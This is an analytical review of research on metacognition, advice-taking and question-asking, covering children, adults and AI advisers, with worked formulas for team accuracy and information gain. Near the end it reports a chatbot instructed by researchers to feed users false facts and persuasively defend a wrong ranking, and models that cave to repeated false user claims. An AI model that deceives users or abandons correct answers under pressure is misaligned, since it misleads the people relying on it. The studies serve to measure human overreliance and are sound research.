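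Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, suspected that the question was part of the problem. An experimenter who has just hidden a toy obviously knows where it is, so the child has little reason to give a helpful answer. In their version, the child's partner could win a sticker by naming the hidden animal and asked the child for help, so the partner needed to know whether the child knew the answer.

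Three-year-olds admitted they didn't know on 81% of trials when a blurry window kept them from identifying the animal, and on 63% when they couldn't see into the box at all. They almost never denied knowing when they had seen the animal clearly. Most of the correct admissions came in response to the partner's first question, so children weren't just changing their answer because an adult had asked twice.

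The partner may not have been the main reason for this success. When Meyer and colleagues removed the partner and had the experimenter ask instead, three-year-olds still admitted ignorance on about 45% of trials, compared with 22% and 30% in two earlier studies. This wasn't significantly different from the 63% with a partner. Other features of the new task may have helped, such as a box with one clear side and one blocked side, which made the difference between knowing and not knowing more obvious.

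These results matter to the debate over Carruthers's view because they remove most of the supposed delay. At least some three-year-olds can say that they don't know, even when they know the possibilities, at about the age when children recognise ignorance in others. That doesn't prove that self-knowledge comes first, or that the two abilities develop independently. Meyer and colleagues didn't ask the children what their partner knew. Five-year-olds also admitted ignorance less often than three-year-olds in the same task (61% compared with 81%), so success at three may depend on details of the situation. To test the order fairly, researchers would need to ask the same children equally difficult questions about their own and someone else's knowledge, and follow them for several years.

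## Whether better metacognition predicts better use of advice

People who judge both themselves and their informant accurately still have to decide what to do when they and the informant disagree. Suppose the woman with high blood pressure thinks ibuprofen is safe for her and a chatbot tells her it isn't. She uses the advice well if she follows it when the chatbot is right and keeps her own view when it is wrong. To measure this, researchers need to know how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice.

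### What it takes to beat the informant

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use these two rates to calculate how accurate a person will be with an AI's help on questions with two possible answers. In their formula, pH is the person's accuracy alone and pA is the AI's. When the two disagree, H is how often the person switches to the AI's answer if it is right, and F is how often they switch if it is wrong:

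team accuracy = pH·pA + pH(1 − pA)(1 − F) + (1 − pH)pA·H

The first term covers questions that the person and the AI both get right. The second covers questions where the AI is wrong and the person keeps their own right answer, and the third covers questions where the person is wrong and switches to the AI's right answer. The formula assumes that the person and the AI make mistakes independently, and that people always keep their answer when the AI gives the same one.

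Suppose a person alone is right 60% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and the person follows 90% of right advice. If they also follow 80% of wrong advice, they end up right 79% of the time, which is much better than working alone but slightly worse than copying the AI every time. If they follow only 30% of wrong advice, they end up right 85% of the time, more than the AI alone.

It is hard to improve accuracy by rejecting advice from a better informant. In this example, the AI would correct the person on 32% of questions and mislead them on 12%, so someone who rejects its answers at random loses more correct answers than they gain. To do better than copying every answer, a person has to reject wrong advice at more than about 2.7 times the rate at which they reject right advice.

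Metacognition can help with this, but only up to a point. A person who can't tell which of their own answers are right, or which advice is good, can do no better than copy the AI and score 80%. Now suppose they know 20% of the answers for certain and know that they are guessing the rest. They are still right 60% of the time on their own, but they can keep the answers they know, take the AI's answers to the rest, and score 84%. If their confidence is calibrated, 84% is the highest score they can reach here through self-knowledge alone. To reach 85%, they also have to notice something about the AI's answers, such as a weak argument or a sign of doubt.

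An AI's confidence can provide such a sign. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave 110 people advice from AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in metacognitive sensitivity. Participants were right about 55% of the time on their own, 67% with the AI whose confidence was uninformative, and 78% with the AIs whose confidence almost perfectly indicated whether their advice was right. Each AI advised only 21 to 23 people, but the trend was clear. People can therefore benefit from an informant's metacognition, whether or not their own is good.

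### Combining independent judgments instead

In real experiments, people follow far less than 90% of right advice. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. For four of the datasets, the researchers had to infer these rates by comparing people who received advice with others who didn't. d′, which measures how well people tell two stimuli apart, can also measure how well they tell right advice from wrong. Switching rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of only about 0.43.

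Berger and colleagues therefore propose that people shouldn't have to judge the AI's advice. A person and an AI answer independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method by combining answers that people in the datasets had given without advice. In all ten datasets, the method was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

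The tie-breakers weren't much better than people who received advice at telling when the AI was right. They sided with it 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong (d′ ≈ 0.48). The main difference was that they sided with the AI more often, perhaps because they had no earlier answer to defend. The AI and the tie-breakers were each right in about 62% of disagreements, compared with 52% for people who received advice. On average, always siding with the AI would have worked about as well as asking a second person, but results varied widely between datasets. In one set of book reviews, for example, people were more accurate than the AI.

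The method depends on having competent tie-breakers. If the AI is right 80% of the time and both people are right 60% of the time, as in the example above, the method gives the right answer only 74% of the time, which is worse than copying the AI. If all three are right 80% of the time, it reaches 90%. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, the method did worse than three versions of AI advice that came with explanations. It also takes more work, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. Still, the woman could do something similar by settling on her own answer before she asks the chatbot, and ringing the pharmacist if the two disagree.

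People who were less accurate on their own gained the most from the method. It beat ordinary AI advice by 8 points for the least accurate third and by 1.9 points for the most accurate third. But accurate and inaccurate people showed no systematic difference in how well they told right advice from wrong, so being good at a task may not make someone good at judging advice about it. Berger and colleagues didn't measure metacognition, so we can't tell from their results whether people with better self-knowledge judge advice better.

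### Seven artificial advisers

In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tested that link directly. The 89 people in their analysis watched a cloud of dots for half a second, marked the direction in which some of the dots had moved together, and rated their chance of being right from 0 to 100% (a random guess would be right 11% of the time). They then saw an adviser's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the true direction. They earned more money for accurate answers and for confidence ratings that separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

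Each person completed 54 rounds with each of seven artificial advisers, which the researchers based on that person's earlier performance. One adviser matched the person in accuracy, average confidence and metacognitive sensitivity, and each of the others differed in one of these respects. Two differed in accuracy, one 20 points higher and the other 20 points lower, and two differed in confidence by the same amounts. The last two differed in metacognitive sensitivity. The correlation between their confidence and being right was about 0.7 for one and about zero for the other, compared with an average of about 0.23 for participants.

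To judge how well people used this advice, the researchers built a Bayesian model that had the same information as the participant. In each round, the model combined both answers and both confidence ratings with what earlier feedback had shown about each party's ability, and calculated the most probable direction of the dots. The researchers used this to work out the ideal weight of advice for that round, and scored participants by how close they came to it. Someone who gave a weight of 0.4 when the ideal was 0.7 was off by 0.3, and so scored 0.7 out of 1. Unlike a simple average, this score penalises people for taking too much advice as well as too little.

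In the first experiment, with 46 people, advice raised accuracy from 42% to 51%. Participants gained 16 percentage points from the more accurate adviser and 11 from the one whose confidence was informative, but the model would have gained 12 and 8 points more, respectively. After advice from the more accurate adviser, participants were still 6 points less accurate than that adviser, so they would have done better by copying the adviser's answers.

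Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.36, although about 0.5 was warranted because the advisers were on average about as accurate as the participants. The average weight stayed below 0.5 even for the adviser who was 20 points more accurate.

People also gave too much weight to an adviser's average confidence and too little to whether the adviser was surer than usual about a particular answer. Other things being equal, they gave about as much extra weight to an adviser whose average confidence was 20 points higher as to one who was 20 points more accurate, even though higher average confidence didn't make an adviser more likely to be right. They slightly underused changes in their own confidence, but underused changes in the adviser's about seven times as much. This is like the woman trusting a pharmacist because he always sounds certain, but barely noticing when he sounds less certain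 than usual.

### Why knowing everyone's abilities didn't help

Participants may have misjudged the advisers. After each set of rounds, they estimated how accurate the adviser was and how confident it had been when right and when wrong. They recognised that the more accurate adviser was better than they were, but estimated the difference at 10 points when it was 20. Even after 54 rounds of feedback, they couldn't reliably distinguish the adviser whose confidence indicated when it was right from the one whose confidence didn't.

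The second experiment therefore removed the need to guess by showing 43 new participants their own accuracy, average confidence and metacognitive sensitivity next to each adviser's before they met the adviser. A graph explained metacognitive sensitivity. Participants could tell the advisers apart in all three respects, but they still gave advice an average weight of only 0.35. Their scores for using advice were just 0.01 higher than in the first experiment, with a plausible range from 0.02 lower to 0.05 higher. However, they responded somewhat better when an adviser was more confident than they were.

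Zonca and colleagues conclude that people have more trouble combining what they know than learning it. This seems right for the first few seconds after seeing an answer, when participants had to apply the figures. But nobody had told them how to use the figures, and few people could work out the ideal weight in their heads, so they might have done better with instruction. Even so, the result counts against the idea that judging oneself and the informant well is enough, because people can know that an adviser is better than they are and still fail to defer when it matters.

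### Which people used advice best

People with better metacognition came closer to the ideal weights. Across both experiments, the link between metacognitive sensitivity and the score for using advice was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.39. Overconfidence predicted worse use of advice even more strongly, at about −0.49. Most participants were very overconfident, by an average of 23 points in the first experiment and 16 in the second, despite learning the right answer after every round.

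Accuracy could explain part of the link with sensitivity, because participants who judged the dots more accurately also had more informative confidence. When Zonca and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the link shrank to the equivalent of a correlation of about 0.26 but remained statistically significant. A measure of metacognitive efficiency gave a similar result, at about 0.29. With 89 people, the true correlation after controlling for accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45, so metacognition may matter a fair amount or hardly at all.

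The model took each person's sensitivity into account, so people whose confidence was a poor guide could follow it less closely without lowering their score. Participants with low sensitivity still made too little use of both their own confidence and the adviser's, and they adjusted less to the adviser's accuracy. Overconfident participants gave advice less weight overall and neglected the adviser's confidence in particular.

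This fits the idea that people who understand their own confidence also make better use of other people's. Baer and colleagues found no such link in children, but those children had no signs of the informants' confidence to interpret, so the two results may be compatible. However, the adults read a percentage on a screen, which isn't quite the same as noticing that someone hesitates.

Zonca and colleagues grouped participants by how close they came to the ideal weights for advice. The closest third gained an average of 13 points in accuracy from advice, and gained 7 even from the adviser who was less accurate than they were. The furthest third gained only 0 to 2 points from most advisers and lost 4 with the less accurate one. The 13 points don't measure the benefit of good metacognition, because the groups were based on how well people used advice rather than on their metacognition, and people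 closer to the ideal weights should gain more since those weights make right answers most likely.

Zonca and colleagues suggest that some people face a triple burden, because those who are least accurate also tend to have poor metacognition and to use advice badly. If so, the people who most need advice benefit least from it. But Berger and colleagues found that less accurate people were no worse at telling right advice from wrong. It is hard to say which result would hold more widely, because the two teams measured the use of advice differently and many people in the ten datasets were judging things they knew something about, such as skin lesions.

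### How far the link can be trusted

The biggest problem is that participants' confidence ratings affect both their metacognition scores and their scores for using advice. Suppose someone feels sure of an answer but carelessly sets the slider to 30%, and the answer turns out to be right. The low rating makes their confidence look less informative, which lowers the first score. It also implies, under the model, that they should rely heavily on the adviser, so sensibly keeping their answer lowers the second. Controlling for accuracy doesn't solve this, because people can judge dots carefully and still rate their confidence carelessly.

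Boredom could also produce the correlation by making some people careless with both their ratings and their final answers. The payments for accuracy and informative confidence should have reduced this problem but probably didn't remove it. Researchers could rule out both explanations by measuring metacognition and the use of advice on different days, and by calculating the ideal weights without the ratings that went into the metacognition score.

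The measurement was better than in most studies. Participants completed 378 rounds with advice, close to the 400 trials that Rahnev recommends for comparing individuals. But 89 people are too few to estimate a modest correlation precisely, and both experiments used the same dots task. Outside the laboratory, people rarely find out straight away whether they were right, and pharmacists don't attach percentages to their answers. Participants also didn't have to consider the advisers' motives. Metacognition may be much less useful when someone has to work out whether a salesman is sincere.

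### Pairs who share their confidence

People can use someone else's confidence very well in other circumstances. In *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), pairs of people watched two brief displays and said which one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each person first answered alone, and if the two disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer.

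The researchers measured how good each person was at the task (s₁ and s₂) from how steeply their answers changed as the difference in contrast grew. They then compared several theories of what the pairs were doing. The one that fitted best assumes that people tell each other how confident they are, and it predicts that the pair's skill can be at most:

pair's skill = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Suppose each person reports how strong their evidence is relative to their own usual noise, and the pair adds the two reports together. Their signals add up to s₁ + s₂, but their noise grows only by a factor of √2, because independent errors partly cancel. Two equally skilled people are therefore about 1.41 times as good together as either is alone.

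Simply adding two people's confidence works badly when one is much less skilled, because it gives both people's confidence the same weight. If one person's skill is 1 and the other's is 0.3, the pair's skill is only 0.92, so the better person would do better alone. The pair only matches its stronger member when the weaker one is about 41% as skilled. If they also weighted each report by that person's skill, the pair's skill could reach √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are their individual skills. This is never worse than the better person alone, but they would need to know how reliable each other's confidence was.

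The results closely matched these predictions. In the first experiment, 15 pairs with fairly similar abilities did better together than their better member did alone. In the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's display on some trials. The pairs then gained no reliable benefit from talking, and when one person was less than 40% as good as the other, most pairs did worse than their better member.

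In one of two further experiments, 14 pairs could see each other's answers but not talk. They did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after each trial. In the other, 11 pairs could talk but never learned the right answer, and they still benefited. For people of similar ability, sharing confidence therefore seems to matter more than feedback.

These pairs came much closer to the best they could achieve than Zonca and colleagues' participants did, possibly because they had to agree on a joint answer, so neither person could stick with their own. People may also convey more by talking than by giving a number on a scale. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Fusaroli and colleagues found that pairs came to use similar language for confidence, and that pairs whose language matched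 more closely gained more accuracy.

Pairs may not always need to talk, though. *Does interaction matter?* describes a study in which always choosing the more confident of two people's answers, without any discussion, did better than either person alone. Like any rule based on confidence, this one works only if confidence tracks accuracy. Koriat found that when people tend to be confident about wrong answers, pairs still follow the more confident person and do worse together than alone. A pair can therefore use each other's confidence very well and still do badly because their metacognition is poor.

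Bahrami and colleagues didn't measure each person's metacognitive sensitivity, so their experiments can't show whether people with better metacognition make better partners. Their formula does imply that both people's confidence needs to be informative. If one person is equally sure of every judgment, the pair can't tell when to listen to that person.

### People who overrate themselves

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), which predates the dots experiments with seven advisers, reported that people who overrate themselves make too little use of AI. The 249 participants answered each four-option logic question alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. After six questions, four of which the AI had got right, they estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

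People who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who estimated it correctly. Their final answers were also less accurate (45% compared with 61%). He et al. conclude that people who overestimate their competence rely too little on AI and do worse as a result.

The conclusion may be true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The researchers calculated overestimation by subtracting each person's final score from their estimate, and that score already depended on how the person had used the advice. If everyone estimated four out of six, someone who rejected good advice and got two right would count as overestimating themselves, while someone who accepted it and got five right would count as underestimating themselves. The two groups would therefore differ in their use of advice even if self-knowledge had no effect on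 it.

Other results suggest that this happened to some extent. People who underestimated their score did best, with 72% of their final answers right. If accurate self-assessment helped people use advice, those who estimated their score correctly should have done best. People who overestimated their score were also worse than those who underestimated it at resisting the AI's wrong suggestions. Pride alone wouldn't explain this, because someone too proud to take advice should be good at rejecting wrong suggestions. But a group that contains many low scorers will include people who made both kinds of mistake, rejecting correct suggestions and accepting wrong ones.

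With only six questions, luck also has a large effect on who seems to overrate themselves. A fairer test would have used confidence in the answers people gave before they saw any advice, as Zonca and colleagues did. Their finding that overconfident people gave advice less weight is better evidence for the same general conclusion. But their overconfidence score also subtracts accuracy from confidence, so it partly reflects how good people are at the task.

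### Advice from language models

Very little of this evidence involves advice from a language model, but one of the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed does. In that dataset, ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, judged whether 40 political headlines were true. It correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but it was unsure about 65% of the true ones and called another 20% of them false. The researchers counted "unsure" as wrong, which gave the model an accuracy of 52%. But an "unsure" answer gives the reader useful information, and a formula in which advice can only be right or wrong leaves that out.

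The planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues used GPT-4, but they tested whether people's level of confidence, rather than better metacognition, predicted their use of advice. Advice on planning a camping trip also isn't simply right or wrong. People can keep most of it, drop a few steps and add their own, so researchers would have to calculate the rates of following right and wrong advice separately for each step. Colombatto and colleagues came close to this by deleting steps from the advice. Participants rarely restored those steps, even though the screen where they requested the advice warned that AI can make mistakes and suggested checking important information.

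## What makes a question to an informant effective

In most advice experiments, including those by Colombatto and colleagues, participants don't write their own questions. Outside the laboratory, people have to decide what to ask, and a badly chosen question can produce little useful information even from a good informant.

### How much an answer is likely to tell

Suppose the woman with high blood pressure wants to know why she keeps getting headaches, and there are eight equally likely causes. Her uncertainty, measured as entropy, is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. She can put yes-or-no questions to a doctor. The expected information gain of a question is the average amount by which the answer will reduce her uncertainty, calculated before she hears it:

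expected information gain = H(before) − average H(after)

If four of the eight causes are side effects of her tablets, she can ask whether it is a side effect. Either answer leaves four causes, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so she gains 1 bit. If she instead asks about a single cause, she has a one-in-eight chance of a yes, which identifies the cause, and a seven-in-eight chance of a no, which leaves seven causes, or 2.81 bits. On average 2.46 bits remain, so she gains only 0.54 bits. If she halves the list each time, she will find the cause in three questions. Asking about one cause at a time takes 4.4 questions on average and can take seven.

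These figures hold only if the doctor is always right. With an informant who answers correctly only 75% of the time, the even split gives 0.19 bits (1 − H(0.75)), and the question about a single cause gives 0.08. Reliability can also change which question is best. If an informant is right 75% of the time about side effects in general but always right about one particular cause, the narrow question is better, at 0.54 bits against 0.19. The broad question is better only if the informant answers it correctly more than about 90% of the time.

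The woman also has to know what she doesn't know. Suppose she has wrongly ruled out four of the eight causes, including the real one. She asks whether it is A or B, then whether it is C. The answer is no both times, so she concludes that it must be D. Both answers are true, but she reaches a false conclusion because she was mistaken about what she knew. If she had ruled out the four causes correctly but didn't trust her memory, she might waste a question confirming it. Choosing a good question therefore requires her to judge both the gaps in her own knowledge and the informant's reliability.

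Expected information gain treats every cause as equally important, but a sensible person might first ask about an unlikely cause that could kill them. A yes-or-no question can yield at most 1 bit, while an open question such as "What is causing my headaches?" could in principle yield all three bits. However, the informant may lack the details needed to answer an open question.

### Recognising good questions and composing them

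People seem to be better at recognising informative questions than at thinking of them. In *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018) used a version of the game Battleship, in which players search for ships hidden on a grid. Participants could ask anything they liked in their own words, and the researchers calculated how informative each question was from the possible arrangements of the ships. People asked creative and useful questions but rarely the best ones. In an earlier conference paper by the same researchers, people who evaluated questions they hadn't written strongly preferred the more informative ones. Rothe and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty is composing a good question from scratch.

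If that is right, the players' self-knowledge was probably adequate, since it is hard to recognise a useful question without some idea of what one needs to find out. But Battleship makes this easy, because players can see which squares are still covered. Someone asking about a headache can't see the gaps in their knowledge this way, so poor metacognition could do more harm there than in the game.

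Language models have had trouble composing questions too. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) used a larger Battleship board and a partner who could see the ships and answer questions. Many of the models tested struggled to ask informative questions compared with 42 human players. In the same study, a search method based on the theory of experimental design increased the expected information gain of models' questions by up to 0.227 bits.

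Children start out testing one possibility at a time. In the game of twenty questions, they try to identify an object from a set and can ask about a group ("Is it a fruit?") or a single object ("Is it the apple?"). *How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?* reviews a study in which about 95% of preschoolers' questions were about single objects, as were 90% of first graders' and 83% of second graders'. In other studies, 80% of fifth graders' questions were about groups. In *How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task*, average information gain also rose with age, from 0.5 for younger children to 0.7 for older children and 0.9 for adults.

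The topic mattered as well as age. In the same experiment, questions about animals had an average information gain of 0.8, compared with 0.7 for questions about professions, perhaps because people have better categories for animals. To ask whether her headache is a side effect, the woman has to know that some of the possible causes belong together as side effects. Someone can be aware of their ignorance and still lack the concepts to ask about it efficiently. People may partly get round this by drawing on earlier questions, since *Seeking New Information With Old Questions* describes how both children and adults reuse and recombine concepts from them.

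### Choosing whom to ask

A good question also has to go to the right informant. In *Development of strategic social information seeking*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2021) gave 218 children aged three to eight a padlocked box each and two keys, one of which worked. Before choosing a key, each child could watch one of four videos of other people trying to open boxes. Only one of these people had the same padlock and keys as the child. Each child did this four times, with different boxes.

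Children chose the useful video 65% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Every age group did better than chance, and the seven- and eight-year-olds were right 90% and 91% of the time. Children could have chosen the right video by matching pictures, without understanding why it would help, but many must have understood what they were watching because they went on to choose the correct key even after seeing someone fail. The person in the useful video sometimes picked the wrong key, and a child who merely copied would have done the same. Children who had watched the useful video chose correctly 88% of the time after seeing a success and 78% after seeing a failure.

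The children's choices weren't purely rational. They picked the useful video 69% of the time when the person in it was their own gender and 60% of the time when the person wasn't, although gender was irrelevant to the padlocks. Only 38% could correctly explain how they had chosen.

Blakey and colleagues predicted that older children would do better because they have a better understanding of what they know, and considered the results consistent with this. However, the researchers didn't measure metacognition, and memory, attention and reasoning also improve a great deal between the ages of three and eight.

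SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues at Uppsala University, in which children aged six and eight could take each of 21 questions either to a parent in a nearby room or to ChatGPT's voice mode. They chose ChatGPT more often than the parent for questions about understanding another person, such as what it means if someone keeps looking at you without speaking. Unlike the padlocks, these questions have no obvious best informant, so the choices can't show whether the children judged their sources well.

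### Whether metacognition predicts better questions

Nobody seems to know whether better metacognition helps people ask more effective questions. Pescetelli and colleagues found that people with higher metacognitive sensitivity were more consistent in asking when they felt unsure, but participants could only choose whether to ask a fixed question. Studies of what people ask have measured other abilities. *What makes this a wug?* found that children's questions were related to their working memory and to how they categorised objects. *Spot the spy*, which introduces an online game for studying questions, notes that much is still unknown about how asking relates to creativity, intelligence and curiosity, let alone metacognition.

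Researchers could test the link by adding a step to a game like Battleship. Before asking a question, participants would say how likely they thought each possibility was. Researchers could then calculate the question's information gain twice, first using the participant's stated beliefs and then using the beliefs that the evidence justified. High information gain on the first calculation but low on the second would suggest that the participant had misjudged what they knew, while low information gain on both would suggest trouble composing questions. The game would have to depend on memory or general knowledge, because a board would show participants what they didn't know. Researchers would also need to test participants' metacognitive efficiency separately.

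Until someone runs such a study, the claim that better metacognition leads to better questions rests mostly on theory. The argument is reasonable, since people can't deliberately ask about a gap in their knowledge that they haven't noticed. But if the main difficulty is composing questions, as it seems to be in Battleship, even excellent self-knowledge might improve people's questions only slightly.

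### Solving problems with a chatbot

There is better evidence about the other judgment people make, which is about what an informant knows. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and some with help from an AI. The AI was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both of which are now old.

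People working alone answered about 56% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama, according to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*. Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* reports that people's accuracy rose by 29 percentage points with help from GPT-4o and by 23 with help from Llama. People using Llama therefore did better than GPT-4o alone, even though Llama alone did worse than people alone.

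To find out who benefited, the researchers used item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate how able people are from how hard the questions are. In its simplest form:

log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

Riedl and Weidmann modeled each person as having two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. In the model, someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and someone one unit more able has a 73% chance. The evidence that the two abilities differ was strong, with a difference in predictive score about five times its standard error. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) gives more details of the analysis.

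Skill at solving problems alone can be distinct from skill at solving them with AI but still related to it. In Riedl and Weidmann's own summary, more able people still did best with AI, although less able people gained more. *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells a tool for measuring how well people work with AI, claims that the first skill doesn't predict the second, which is hard to reconcile with that summary.

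Riedl and Rosas report that people improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone, and that those who gained most on these questions tended to gain most on the others too (a correlation of 0.80). This is good evidence that people weren't just copying the AI's answers and that the conversation itself added something. But an AI that fails a question when given only the text may succeed when someone breaks the question into steps, so "couldn't solve alone" partly reflects how the AI was asked. People also went from a wrong answer to a right one on 31% to 38% of the hardest questions, compared with 17% to 19% of the easiest. This difference is less impressive than it sounds, because people had more wrong answers to correct on the hard questions.

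Theory of mind predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone. The researchers measured it from what participants wrote to the AI. According to *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators*, signs of theory of mind included telling the AI "I'm a beginner in physics" and asking whether it could be wrong. Accepting answers unchecked, or telling the AI to "answer this question" without including the question, counted as signs of its absence.

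Riedl and Weidmann also found that when someone did more perspective-taking than usual on a question, the AI's replies to it tended to be better. People who were good at solving problems alone did not get better replies.

### Verbal skill, effort and other explanations

Some people write more clearly than others, and clear writing would help them use a chatbot whether or not they thought about what the chatbot knew. The absence of a link with solo performance counts against a broad version of this explanation, because people who read and reason well should also have done better alone. It doesn't rule out a narrower version based on writing skill, since someone can answer a physics question alone without writing a sentence.

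Moment-to-moment changes in a person's perspective-taking are more informative here. Writing ability hardly varies from one question to the next, so it can't explain why the same person got better replies when they took the AI's perspective.

Effort is harder to rule out as an explanation. General laziness should have hurt people's solo answers too, but some people may work hard alone and stop trying when an AI will do the work. Effort also varies between questions, so someone who finds a problem interesting may write a longer message, explain more and get a better reply without thinking any harder about what the AI knows. An experiment could separate effort from thinking about what the AI knows by randomly assigning people to spend the same amount of time either adding relevant context or polishing their wording.

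A more basic problem is that the measure of theory of mind includes some of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A person who doesn't give the AI the question will get a bad reply, whatever their theory of mind. Riedl and Rosas report that people with a theory-of-mind score of zero got no benefit from AI, and treat this as a sign that the benefit depends on engaging with it. But some of those people may have got no benefit only because they didn't give the AI the question. The estimate was also very uncertain (−0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70), so it is compatible with a real benefit or real harm. A standard theory-of-mind test, taken before participants used the AI, would be much more convincing.

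The score may also measure more than theory of mind. People have to judge their own knowledge to say "I'm a beginner in physics" accurately. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes thinking about other minds as something like metacognitive monitoring applied to other individuals. If the two are partly one ability, a score based on dialogue may pick up both. Riedl and Weidmann's result could then be indirect evidence that metacognition matters, but their data don't separate it from theory of mind.

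### Context, challenges and confidence

Some of the messages that counted as theory of mind gave the AI context, and others challenged an answer it had already given. A person can also ask an AI how sure it is. Each of these can improve what the person learns for a different reason.

Context makes an informant's answers more accurate. If a woman names her blood-pressure tablets and this raises a chatbot's accuracy from 75% to 95% on a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, the information she can expect to gain from the same question rises from 0.19 bits to 0.71. (The percentages are invented, and the gains are calculated from them.) But she can only supply context that she recognises as relevant. If a pharmacist asks which tablets she takes, she doesn't need to know that they matter.

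Challenging an informant is useful only if it responds differently when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a chatbot is right 75% of the time and, when a user asks "Are you sure?", backs down on 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. An answer it stands by is then 86% likely to be right, and an answer it withdraws is 50% likely to be right. If it backed down equally often on right and wrong answers, the probability would stay at 75% whichever way it responded.

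Real models can err in both directions. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which researchers repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation. The most resistant model agreed with it in 0.08% of its replies and the least resistant in 12.3%, and some models switched back and forth. So insisting on one's own view is a poor way to test an answer, at least with the less resistant models. Asking for a reason or a source seems better, since the woman can check those elsewhere.

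Asking an AI how sure it is can help a person decide which of its answers to use. Suppose the AI says it is sure half the time and unsure the other half, and is right 95% of the time when sure and 55% when unsure. Asking doesn't change its overall accuracy of 75%, but it raises the average information gained from a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers from 0.19 bits to 0.36. Asking adds no information if the AI's stated confidence is unrelated to its accuracy.

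Models may be limited in what they can report about themselves. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) mentions a 2025 study in which most models could not predict the probabilities they assign to pieces of text any better than another, identical model could. That is a narrow test, and a model doesn't need private access to its own workings to report that it is bad at, say, drug doses. The woman could check by asking it about several drugs she knows well and seeing whether it expresses less confidence when it is wrong. This works only if she is right about which drugs she knows well.

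### Behaviour that goes with overreliance

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, studied what people do when a chatbot gives them false information. Their 77 participants, recruited from two universities, had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: ranking 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and had instructions to give a wrong ranking, 11 altered details from the article and 20 false facts about the trip.

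For the article and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance by how many of the planted errors ended up in people's work. For the ranking, they compared each person's performance with and without the chatbot. They also recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, split the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, and used a clustering program to find recurring patterns. Of 154 clusters, 54 were reliable enough to keep, and 18 of those were associated with particularly high or low overreliance.

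In the trip task, people who relied too much on the chatbot typically pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while people who relied on it less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. In the summaries, overreliant people tended to move large blocks of text, while those who relied on the chatbot less tended to change particular words. Reading the task carefully before using the chatbot was associated with low overreliance and never appeared in a high-overreliance cluster. In the ranking task, some overreliant people switched to the chatbot and back for every item, while others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.

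Some of this is close to true by definition, since anyone who pastes in a paragraph full of errors and doesn't edit it will hand in those errors. The differences in what people asked are more informative. One participant with low overreliance asked what conditions on the moon were like and how each item might be useful, then made the ranking alone. Several with high overreliance asked for the ranking itself. Answers about conditions on the moon give a person something to reason with, and a false answer may conflict with what else they know. A finished list gives them fewer chances to notice a mistake. These examples come from a few people's descriptions of their own strategies, so they illustrate the difference but don't show how much it matters.

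Nine people in a high-overreliance cluster paused for a long time during the ranking task and then sent the chatbot follow-up messages, often to question its answer. One objected that there is no air on the moon. Another said they discussed a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". Liu and colleagues interpret this as monitoring without control, meaning that people noticed something might be wrong but didn't check another source.

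That interpretation fits what several participants wrote, but the study's design may make them look worse than they are. The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its false ranking with convincing reasons, so it would argue for the ranking however well someone challenged it. Asking it about the ranking again was therefore worthless in terms of information gain, but participants couldn't have known that. The same questions might have helped with a chatbot that sometimes admits its mistakes. The time limit may also have discouraged people from looking elsewhere.

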